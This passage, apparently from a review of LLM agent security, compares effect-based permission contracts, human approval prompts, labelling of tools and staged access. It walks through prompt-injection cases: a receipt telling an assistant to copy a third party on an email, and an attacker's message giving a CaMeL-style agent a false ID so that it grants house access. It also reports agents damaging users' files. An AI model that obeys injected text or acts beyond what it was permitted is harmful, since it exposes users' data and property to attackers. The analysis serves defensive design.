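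Wei and Xiong argued in November 2026 that permissions should therefore name effects, such as "disclose this summary to Alice". Each tool would come with an effect contract, a signed description of everything a particular call could do. Let *C* be the set of effects the user has permitted and *κ*(*c*) the effects listed in the contract for a call *c*. The system allows the call only if *κ*(*c*) ⊆ *C*. If the contract is complete, the actual effects are all in *κ*(*c*), so

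actual effects of *c* ⊆ *κ*(*c*) ⊆ *C*.

In the paper's example, an assistant prepares a quarterly expense summary for the user's manager, Alice. One receipt contains an instruction to copy in Bob from finance. If the model follows this instruction, it calls the email tool with Bob's address. The system refuses the call because its contract lists a disclosure to Bob, which is not in *C*, and the injected text can't expand what the user permitted.

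The proof depends on complete contracts and on a check at every point where an effect can occur. When another company runs a service, someone has to work out the contract from the service's documentation and behaviour. The system blocks useful work if the contract lists too much and lets harm through if it lists too little. Wei and Xiong acknowledge both problems and have not measured a working system.

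A user may also have to let the agent look up a detail of the request. Ji and colleagues attacked CaMeL, a design in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone and another reads outside text. In their attack, a homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's text in that message supplied a different ID, so the agent followed its plan exactly and gave the attacker access. Under Wei and Xiong's scheme, the homeowner could specify which source may supply the ID, such as an address book that strangers can't edit.

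Limits also have to apply to the combined actions of all the agents working on a task. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user receives two items. To prevent this, each agent has to reserve the purchase in a shared record before making it. The same record can stop an agent from ordering again when a connection fails and the agent can't tell whether the first order went through.

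Wei and Xiong conclude that people should control agents through authorization rather than through the model's alignment. That goes too far for work that requires judgement. The summary for Alice may contain invented figures, and sending it would still be a permitted effect.

### What the restrictions cost

The most visible drawback is blocked work. In Noyan's test, almost a quarter of tasks would have failed or needed someone to grant more access. Asking a person only in those cases would mean far fewer prompts than asking them to approve every action. But an agent that someone has misled can also ask for access, and the person may grant it. In Yan's study, the participants who wrote rules approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

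People also stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that had damaged files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt might show "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. These reports can't be used to estimate how often such damage occurs, but they show why a prompt for every command is a poor safeguard.

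Agents can work with fewer and clearer approval prompts. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to the exact effect of an action. On 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, the agents completed every task with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. The approvers were simulated, though, and did not get tired or distracted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews other designs, in which the user approves a whole plan at once. These designs need fewer prompts, but the user approves the plan before the agent has read the web page that may change it.

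Labelling also takes work, and labelling mistakes cause enforcement mistakes. Yan built a separate program that uses a model to sort tools by their consequences, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. People can correct such labels, as Ji and colleagues did, but a correct label becomes wrong when the tool changes, as postmark-mcp did.

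None of these methods prevents all harm within permitted access. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether an action was allowed, but also whether it matched their request, whether they could undo it and whether they could find out afterwards what had happened. An agent allowed to edit a document can ruin it without exceeding its permissions, and a saved earlier version is then more useful than a stricter rule.

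### The case for broad access

Zhou and Zhang give the best argument for broad access, which is that an agent may find the right file or tool only after seeing intermediate results. Narrow access can then stop it just as it becomes useful. The people who switched off their prompts had a similar but more practical reason, since an agent that prompts them hundreds of times saves them little time.

Noyan's results weaken the argument for giving agents broad access for ordinary office tasks. On average, the tasks needed only about 15 per cent of the risk-weighted access, so uncertainty about one task hardly justifies permanent access to everything. But someone had been able to list the permissions for each task beforehand. That would be much harder for a personal agent that pursues a goal for weeks, so the case for broader access is stronger there.

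Zhou and Zhang suggest granting access in stages. The agent first gets limited permission to explore, then looks for a plan that fits the access it already has, and asks for more only if it finds none. The choice of plan matters because two plans can produce the same report while one sends records to an outside analysis service and the other processes them locally. A system that minimises permissions only after the agent has chosen the outside service will still approve sending the records there. Exploration is also risky because the agent may read both private data and an attacker's text, so it is safest while the agent cannot send anything out.

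Wei and Xiong would also let agents keep standing permission to read and to make reversible changes, but require fresh human approval for payments, disclosures and physical actions. People would then review the actions where mistakes do the most harm. Yan's results suggest backing human approval with fixed limits wherever a company can define them. A limit of $50 per refund stops a refund of $5,000 even if a tired employee would have approved it. The company also needs a limit on the total across all the agent's tasks, because the agent could still issue a hundred refunds of $50.
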